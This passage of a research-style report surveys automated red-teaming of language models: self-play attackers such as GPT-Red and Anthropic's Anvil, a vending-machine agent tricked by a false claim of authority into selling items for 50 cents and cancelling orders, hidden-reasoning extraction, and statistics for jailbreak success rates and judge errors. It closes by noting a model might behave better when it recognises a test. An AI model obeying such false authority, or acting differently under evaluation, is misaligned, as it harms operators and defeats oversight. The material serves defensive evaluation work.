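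The paper cautions that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than human testers in general, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it didn't consider. This limit is important because the experiment gave GPT-Red a scenario, a goal and a place to write, while a large part of a human tester's job is noticing that some part of a product could be attacked.

Two other tests were closer to real use. In the first, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

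The second target was a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that takes messages from customers. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then used a false claim of authority to get the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

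OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2. It used attacks from GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6, its newest model in July 2026. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios and could test drafts of its attacks, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This rate had fallen steadily from one model to the next. All the human-written attacks from the competition failed on GPT-5.6, although a grading error caused one to be recorded as a success.

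The figure of under 4% may be too high for the risk in a finished product, because the test left out the other protections around the model. But it may also be too low, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker used in the test. GPT-Red could adapt during the test, which made it harder than a replay of old attacks, but GPT-Red had been trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5.

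The company also ran tests that were less like GPT-5.6's training. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested GPT-5.6 on sets of tasks it had kept out of training, including all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of the attacks in the best of these tests and a much smaller share in some others, though always more than half.

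Progress was larger on one known kind of attack, direct injections that imitate a model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of them, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would show how many weaknesses remain that GPT-Red never learned to exploit. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers and defenders this way, and to give the attacker more practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

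### Goals unseen in training

An attacker can also become outdated when developers start to worry about new kinds of failure. Padmakumar and colleagues at Nvidia wanted an attacker that could work from a plain description of a goal it had never practised. They say ordinary content-safety judges tend to overlook failures such as writing malware or recommending software packages that don't exist, which a criminal could exploit.

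The goals come from the testing tool garak. The team used some for training and held back others, which it chose because they are rare or absent in content-safety data. For each goal, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, receives only the description and writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise a request, and criteria for deciding whether a response achieves it. The program combines the examples and disguises into instructions for the attacker, Qwen3-8B.

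A judge applies these criteria during training, while garak's detectors count the successes on unseen goals. The test uses 29,400 sets of instructions for unseen goals, compared with 36,220 for training.

The untrained Qwen3-8B received the same detailed instructions, which made it a fairly strong baseline, so the trained attackers' advantage on these goals must come from training. However, the larger model also supplies examples and disguises for new goals at test time. The attacker has learned to carry out an unfamiliar plan well, but the experiment doesn't test whether it could have come up with the plan. The experiment also doesn't test how such an attacker copes with a defender that learns, because the targets were fixed. GPT-Red's coding-agent and vending-machine tests are some evidence that practice on a wide range of scenarios, combined with self-play, also carries over to new scenarios.

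### Anvil

In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported that an automated system did better than people at finding weaknesses in the company's protections against biological weapons. Between April and September, the company paid outside testers for jailbreaks that got past its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous exchanges. The testers were given eight questions and three generations of classifiers, and the company then gave the automated system the same ones.

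The system's best result beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations and equaled it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human testing had taken weeks to months.

The system is called Anvil, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press summary of the company's later announcement. Anvil is built on Claude, and neither account describes it as trained by self-play. The summary also gives results for two other kinds of test.

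| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: combinations of task and protected model broken | 2 of 22 tried | 24 of 24 |
| Hidden reasoning: requests sent before the first serious leak | about 102,200 | 435 |

(The human experts reported 11 successes in cybersecurity. In nine of them, a less protected model had written or run some of the attack code, so Anthropic did not count those.)

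These comparisons strongly favour Anvil, but they may not be entirely fair. 智东西 mentions that Anvil has tools to examine the classifiers' scores, which outside testers would probably not see. Anthropic also ran the tests and decided what counted as severe.

People still found a wider range of attacks. Claude sorted samples of both sides' biosecurity attacks into 54 kinds. Human testers found 48 of these (89%) and Anvil found 36 (67%), with 30 in common. Anvil's results were more serious, however, with higher average scores in 21 of the 30 shared kinds.

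Anthropic also used Anvil to compare successive versions of the classifier that keeps a model's hidden reasoning from leaking. The results show that testing with old attacks can overstate how much a classifier has improved. When the company replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4% in the newest version. But Anvil, which can adapt, still got through with about three times as much effort. On Opus 5.5, the number of requests it needed for half of its sessions to produce a serious leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003.

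The success rate of real users' attempts to extract hidden reasoning also fell, from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1 and from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Anthropic made other improvements over the same period, so it doesn't credit Anvil with the whole change.

### Reasons to withhold a strong attacker

A developer can use a strong attacker to find a model's weaknesses before release, and a criminal with a copy of the attacker could exploit the same weaknesses afterwards. GPT-Red can find working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and it took control of a vending machine agent that it had practised on only in simulation. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker is much smaller, but with the help of a larger model it can pursue a new goal described in ordinary language, so its user would need little expertise.

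This danger remains after developers fix the newest model, because many businesses still use older ones. OpenAI found that attacks from GPT-Red's training worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Developers also can't recall or fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

A working attacker would also reveal a good deal about a company's defences. Anthropic leaves some details out of its public roadmap, partly to avoid telling hostile groups too much about its current protections. An attacker that has learned to get past those protections could be more useful to such groups than a description of them.

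The model inside an attacker may be the part a company most needs to withhold. According to 智东西, the usual safeguards blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions when Anthropic left them on the model that runs it. Someone who obtained the rest of Anvil but had only ordinary access to Claude would probably get little use from it.

Withholding an attacker model works only while others can't build a similar one. Liu and colleagues published code for self-play, as did Tan and colleagues. Padmakumar and colleagues turned a small model into an effective attacker despite its safety training, and Franco's attacks on Claude in 2026 used open models with their safety training removed. None of these attackers had training comparable to GPT-Red's, so withholding one that strong probably still delays its misuse.

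When a company keeps its attacker secret, outside researchers can't check the company's success rates, and smaller developers can't use the attacker to repair their own models. The company could reduce both problems by running the attacker on other developers' models at their request and letting independent evaluators watch, without giving anyone a copy.

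## What success rates and coverage figures can show

GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6, while Franco's tree searches on three Claude models succeeded 5% to 9% of the time. These rates don't establish that GPT-5.6 is safer, because the tests used different goals, judges and numbers of prompts per recorded result. Several teams have measured the effects of such choices on success rates, which are often larger than the differences between attacks.

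### Many tries at one request

If tries were independent, an attack that works 2% of the time would succeed at least once in 100 tries about 87% of the time. Real tries are not independent, mainly because some requests are much easier to break than others. In every row of the table, the attack works on 2% of tries, averaged over 100 requests.

| How the successes are spread | Requests broken within 100 tries |
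|---|---|
| Every request works 2% of the time | 87% |
| Half work 4% of the time, the rest never | 49% |
| Two always work, the rest never | 2% |

A tester who knows only the success rate per try therefore can't calculate the rate within 100 tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how the difficulty varies and use it to predict the results of longer searches. They assume that the chance of success differs between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N<sup>−α</sup>. If S<sub>n</sub> is the share broken within n tries, the predicted share within N tries is

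1 − (1 − S<sub>n</sub>)(n/N)<sup>α</sup>

For example, if an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% within 1,000. A larger α means faster growth. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

The team tested the formula with three attackers, two targets and two judges on 159 HarmBench requests. Its predictions for 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate directly, was off by 12.04 points because it gives a request with no successes in 100 tries zero chance of ever succeeding. The fitted α holds only for the requests in the test, so it must be measured again for a different set.

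The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of tries grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attacker called ADV-LLM beat a program that randomly changes letters and capitals when each had one try. By the fifteenth try, the random program was ahead, and within 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

The same thing happens with defences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested a defence called SAGE, which has the target assess each request before answering it. On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of single tries, but 12 of 100 requests still got through at least once within 100 tries each. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of tries, but only 10 requests got through. The classifier let through about 440 tries, compared with about 20 for SAGE, but they were concentrated on a few requests. SAGE's safety decision is part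 of the target's randomly sampled output, so every new try gives the attacker another chance at a favourable decision.

Sometimes 100 tries are effectively one try repeated. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their early experiments, where they had used a fixed prompt and turned off the target's random sampling, so the responses differed only through small irregularities in the computation. After they fixed the mistake, nearly all the responses were distinct. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request.

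If the tries are truly separate, a tester can reuse them to calculate success rates for smaller numbers of tries. Suppose M stored tries at a request include s successes. The chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in 100 tries, ten tries would include a success about 27% of the time. This doesn't work for PAIR or TAP, whose later prompts depend on earlier responses.

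### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons between attacks are unsound. Two success rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same kind of quantity. In their analogy, a medical trial measures survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other. The higher survival rate doesn't show which treatment is better, however many patients took part.

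Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of Generation Exploitation, an attack that sends plain requests and varies the settings that control how randomly the target model samples words. Its designers reported a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, but they sampled 392 responses per request for their own attack and only one for GCG. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the success rate per response stayed near 20% under most settings. More random settings mainly made the responses more varied, which helps an attack that needs only one success among many responses.

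Repeating a plain request can do about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. The same team sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, with very random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on that model, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the small difference between 83% and 88% means little. The earlier comparison gave the plain requests only one try each, which made the jailbreaks look much more useful than they were.

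Nguyen and colleagues also recommend giving plain requests as many tries as the attack gets. In one of their experiments, changing the number of tries reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B. A fixed fictional template succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses each. When both attacks could use at most five responses per request, the template succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack's rate may have dropped partly because the team also cut its starting points from five to one.

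The requests may not be harmful. Many of the 160 above were ordinary questions, such as how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests is therefore little evidence that a model is unsafe.

### Rare successes and imperfect judges

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 100 of them (1%) succeed. The judge correctly identifies all 100 but also marks 2% of the 9,900 failures as successes, which adds 198 false successes. About two-thirds of the 298 recorded successes are then false. This share rises as real successes become rarer, so a judge that was accurate enough for the models of 2023 may be useless for a much more resistant model.

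If the tester knows the judge's error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (c − f)

Here c is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of other responses that it wrongly passes. In the example, the formula corrects the recorded rate of 2.98% back to 1%. But when successes are rare, a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. If the tester put f at 2.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would fall to 0.5%.

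The more times an attacker tries each request, the more likely it is that a judge will wrongly count at least one response as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly passes 1% of responses, and its mistakes are independent, about 39.5% of requests will have at least one false success after 50 tries. Under the same assumption, even an error rate of 0.1% would produce a false success on 63% of requests after 1,000 tries. Some of the very high success rates that Feng and colleagues measured at 1,000 tries may therefore be partly due to judges' mistakes. For one combination of attacker and target, the success rate was 97.6% according to one of their judges and 88.0% according to the other.

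A bad judge can make an ineffective attack look like the best one. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. A judge that only checked for typical refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. A language model that assessed how specific and convincing each answer was gave it 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. Of the 50 final responses the team read, 31 were merely translations of the request back into English.

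In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges pass answers that look dangerous but are wrong. They collected 154 responses in which a model gave a deliberately false answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. They also tested the judges on 262 responses that people had labelled as successes or failures. All the judges used Gemini 3 Flash.

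| Judge | Deliberately wrong answers passed | Real successes caught | Recorded successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language-model judge | 57.8% | 75.9% | 93.6% |
| The same with web search | 57.1% | 76.1% | 91.8% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 65.0% | 90.5% |
| SEAV, the team's own method | 42.2% | 97.4% | 85.7% |

SEAV splits a response into steps, checks each step with a web search, checks that the steps are in a workable order, and scores whether somebody could follow them. It passed the fewest wrong answers, but still passed more than two in five of them. Nobody checked each answer individually, so some may have been correct by accident. On the labelled responses, SEAV was about as accurate overall as StrongREJECT. It is also slow and expensive, taking about nine hours and $200 for 1,000 responses run one after another.

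The figures in the last column depend on how common real successes are, so a tester can't assume that SEAV's 85.7% will hold in another search. About 45% of the labelled responses were real successes. The published figures imply that SEAV wrongly counted about 19 of the other 145, or 13%, as successes. If it made mistakes at that rate in a search where only 1% of attempts succeed, only about 7% of its recorded successes would be real. The actual figure would probably be higher, since most failed attempts end in a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise.

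Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to responses that four earlier collections had labelled as successes. It rejected 22%, 35% and 51% of them in three collections and none in the fourth. Each sample had fewer than 80 responses, and a rejection doesn't prove that the original label was wrong. Part of the disagreement is over whether a wrong answer should count as a success. A wrong answer still shows that a model's training to refuse has failed, and for some requests, such as those for sexual material about children, any cooperation is unacceptable. But wrong answers matter much less when the aim is to measure how much a criminal could learn.

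A developer can report both how many requests got any harmful response and how many got one specific enough to use, as Zhang and colleagues did. Under SAGE, their strongest attack got a harmful response to 67, 22 and 15 of 100 requests on three targets, and one specific enough to use for 24, 8 and 1.

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every model, because the judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both truly fail 50% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge misses real failures more often on one target and raises false alarms more often on the other, so the recorded failure rates average 46% and 60%. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target and each attack. The score is least trustworthy when the judge also guided the search for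 failures, as the classifier in Wen and colleagues' reward did.

### What the attacker was told to look for

The wording of the attacker's instructions also affects the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and some defined harm in detail while others didn't define it.

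The team then changed only the instructions and kept the attacker and its search method, PAIR, the same. They took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model adapt each to three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail. The levels for physical harm, for instance, were physical harm in general, loss of life, and one named poison. This produced 45 versions, and the team sent 100 attacks from each to five targets. After technical failures, 20,812 responses remained.

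| Feature of the instructions | Success rate per attack |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%, but for the other two subjects, success fell as the instructions became more specific. One likely reason is that naming a poison leads the attacker to a request that the target was trained to refuse, while a broad instruction lets the attacker find requests that the target is less well protected against.

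The results for examples and definitions are less certain than they appear in the table. The team compared the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways, rather than adding or removing examples and definitions experimentally. The result for definitions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

The choice of harm affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target. In the team's statistical model, a typical change of harm shifted those odds by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target by 1.31. A low success rate may therefore reflect which harms testers were told to seek as much as the model they tested. Feffer and colleagues conclude that testers should publish their instructions, or at least describe them, and that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

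### Written policies instead of example requests

HarmBench and similar benchmarks define harm by a list of requests. A developer can train a model to refuse everything on the list without making it much safer against other requests. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) propose starting from written policies instead. Each policy describes a whole category of forbidden content, such as defamation or help with violent crime, and the attacker model generates the requests. To cover a new risk, the developer writes a new policy rather than a new set of requests.

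In the basic version, an open model with 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3, receives one policy and writes thousands of prompts. It gets no list of tactics and never revises a prompt. The target responds five times to each, and a prompt succeeds only if the judge, Llama Guard 3, finds all five responses unsafe, which makes a chance error by the judge less likely to count. Prompts that closely resemble earlier successes don't count. The team used 14 policies and reported four figures:

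- **Success rate** is the share of prompts that succeed, averaged over the policies.
- **Coverage** is the share of policies for which more than 10% of prompts succeed.
- **Diversity** is the number of different topics among 1,000 successful prompts, found by grouping their embeddings.
- **Fidelity** measures how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. A small language model trained on real prompts rates how predictable each text is, and a higher score means more like a real user.

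The team then trained the attacker with DPO, choosing pairs of preferred and rejected prompts to favour different goals. Training on successful prompts paired with failed ones raises the success rate. Removing near-duplicates from the pairs raises diversity, and fidelity rises when the team adds pairs in which the preferred prompt reads more like something a user would write. The target model in the table is Llama 3.1 8B.

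| Attacker | Policies covered | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid an earlier topic | 8 of 14 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, steered towards users' style | 8 of 14 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained for success | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
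| Trained for success and fidelity | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

(The paper prints 85.9% where the table has 12 of 14, which is 85.7%.)

Training for success alone more than doubled the success rate but made the prompts less varied and less like those of real users. Training for success, variety and similarity to real users' prompts together improved every figure over the untrained attacker, though the success rate was about eight points lower than with training for success alone. Hu and colleagues call their trained attacker Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other attacker is at least as good on every measure and better on one, but the table supports this only for the versions they tried.

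The best version depends on its purpose. One suggestion is to favour coverage when looking for new risks, diversity when collecting material for safety tuning, and fidelity when estimating how often real users will encounter a failure.

Training the attacker on the nine policies that the untrained attacker had covered raised its success rate two- to fourfold, both on those nine and on the policies it had not trained on. With more than 3,000 training examples per policy, the gain on the policies it had not trained on shrank. The attacker also still succeeded after the developer safety-tuned the target. After two rounds of tuning, the success rate of an attacker retrained each round fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, while the untrained attacker's fell from 21.1% to 13.7%.

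The coverage figure can hide many failures. The attacker wrote 20,000 prompts per policy, so a policy on which 9% of them work has 1,800 successful prompts and still counts as not covered. The threshold is useful for comparing attackers, but a policy that is "not covered" may be far from safe. A covered policy, like a filled cell in Rainbow Teaming's grid, isn't fully explored. The number of topics gives some idea of how much of the policy the attacker reached.

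### Weak attackers and strong targets

An attacker may also find nothing because it is less capable than its target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target on 50 HarmBench requests. They used four methods, including PAIR and TAP, allowed up to 25 tries per request, and kept the best method's result for each pair. They removed the attackers' safety training beforehand so that refusals to attack would not affect the results.

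As a measure of capability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to break. The team converted each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)) and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's to get the capability gap δ. Converting the success rate S in the same way gives roughly a straight line:

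ln(S/(1 − S)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

These are the median values over most of the targets. By this formula, an attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests when it and the target have equal scores. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 50%, it succeeds on 83%. If the scores are reversed, it succeeds on 4%.

Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training, and the team left them out of the fit for all targets. The curve fitted to targets from the Qwen2.5 family predicted results on several newer commercial models fairly well. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in the social sciences than in science and engineering. The team suggests that persuasion may be part of the skill, but multiple-choice questions don't test persuasion directly.

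Panfilov and colleagues then forecast how human testers would do against future models, assuming that a person scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula predicts a success rate of 11% against a model that scores 95% and 0.7% against one that scores 99%. These forecasts are sensitive to small changes in test scores, because a few questions near the top of the test change δ a lot. The forecasts also treat a person as a fixed language-model attacker, although people learn from one request to the next.

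Later evidence supports the general direction of the forecast. When Feffer and colleagues repeated their experiment with an unnamed frontier model, that model succeeded more often as an attacker than their open model had, and it was harder to break as a target. All the competition's human-written attacks failed against GPT-5.6, which also fits the forecast, though that model had been trained specifically to resist such attacks.

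Some results fit the exact relation less well. In Morasso and colleagues' experiment, an 8-billion-parameter attacker did far better than a 70-billion-parameter one when both used TAP against the same target. When Hu and colleagues sent one set of prompts to small and large versions of the same models, the target's size made almost no difference. The success rate was 21.1% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 19.8% on the 70-billion-parameter version. Specialised training can also make a model a better attacker without making it more capable in general, as GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 suggests. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their measure might miss this effect.

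More tries can make up for a weaker attacker. The program that succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 tries used no attacker model and only changed letters at random. Jailbreak-Zero's untrained attacker wrote 1,000 prompts per request, tested them on two small open models and sent the best 30 to the real target. It succeeded on 99.5% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and 96.0% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fitted curve describes only short searches with four particular methods, and a weak attacker that fails in 25 tries may still succeed in 1,000.

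### Failures that are on nobody's list

Nobody has a complete list of a model's failures, so a tester can't calculate what share of them a search has found. Published coverage figures instead measure how much of a list written beforehand the search covered. For example, Wei and colleagues found 47 failures in GPT-OSS-20B and reported full coverage, by which they meant coverage of their six categories.

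A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. When an attack succeeds on none of 100 requests, its true success rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Zhang and colleagues give for such a result. This limit applies only to that attack with that number of tries, so it doesn't cover tactics the attacker never used.

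How often successes repeat gives some indication of what a search has missed. Suppose a tester sorts an attacker's 200 successes by tactic and finds ten tactics that occur only once. A standard estimate of the chance that the next success will use a new tactic is 10/200, or 5%. If every tactic has turned up many times, more of the same search will probably add little. But the estimate would also be near zero for an attacker that keeps repeating one prompt, so it can show when to stop or change a search but not whether the target is safe.

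With two separate searches, a tester can estimate how many kinds of attack exist, the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked. In Anthropic's biosecurity tests, people found 48 kinds of attack and Anvil found 36, with 30 in common. If the searches were independent and every kind was equally easy to find, the total would be about 48 × 36 / 30, or 58, compared with the 54 that the two searches found. The true total is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easy kinds, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any kinds that neither search could find.

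Held-out attacks, which the developer keeps out of safety tuning, can show whether a repair works beyond the prompts used to make it. The result applies only to similar attacks, and it can vary widely depending on how much the held-out attacks differ from the training material, as it did in GPT-Red's held-out tests. Searching the repaired model for new attacks is a harder test, as Rainbow Teaming showed, but it finds only failures that its method can produce and its judge can detect.

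All of these estimates assume that the target model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it recognises the test and behaves better than usual, the estimates will understate its failures. More tries won't correct this, because they are part of the same recognisable test.
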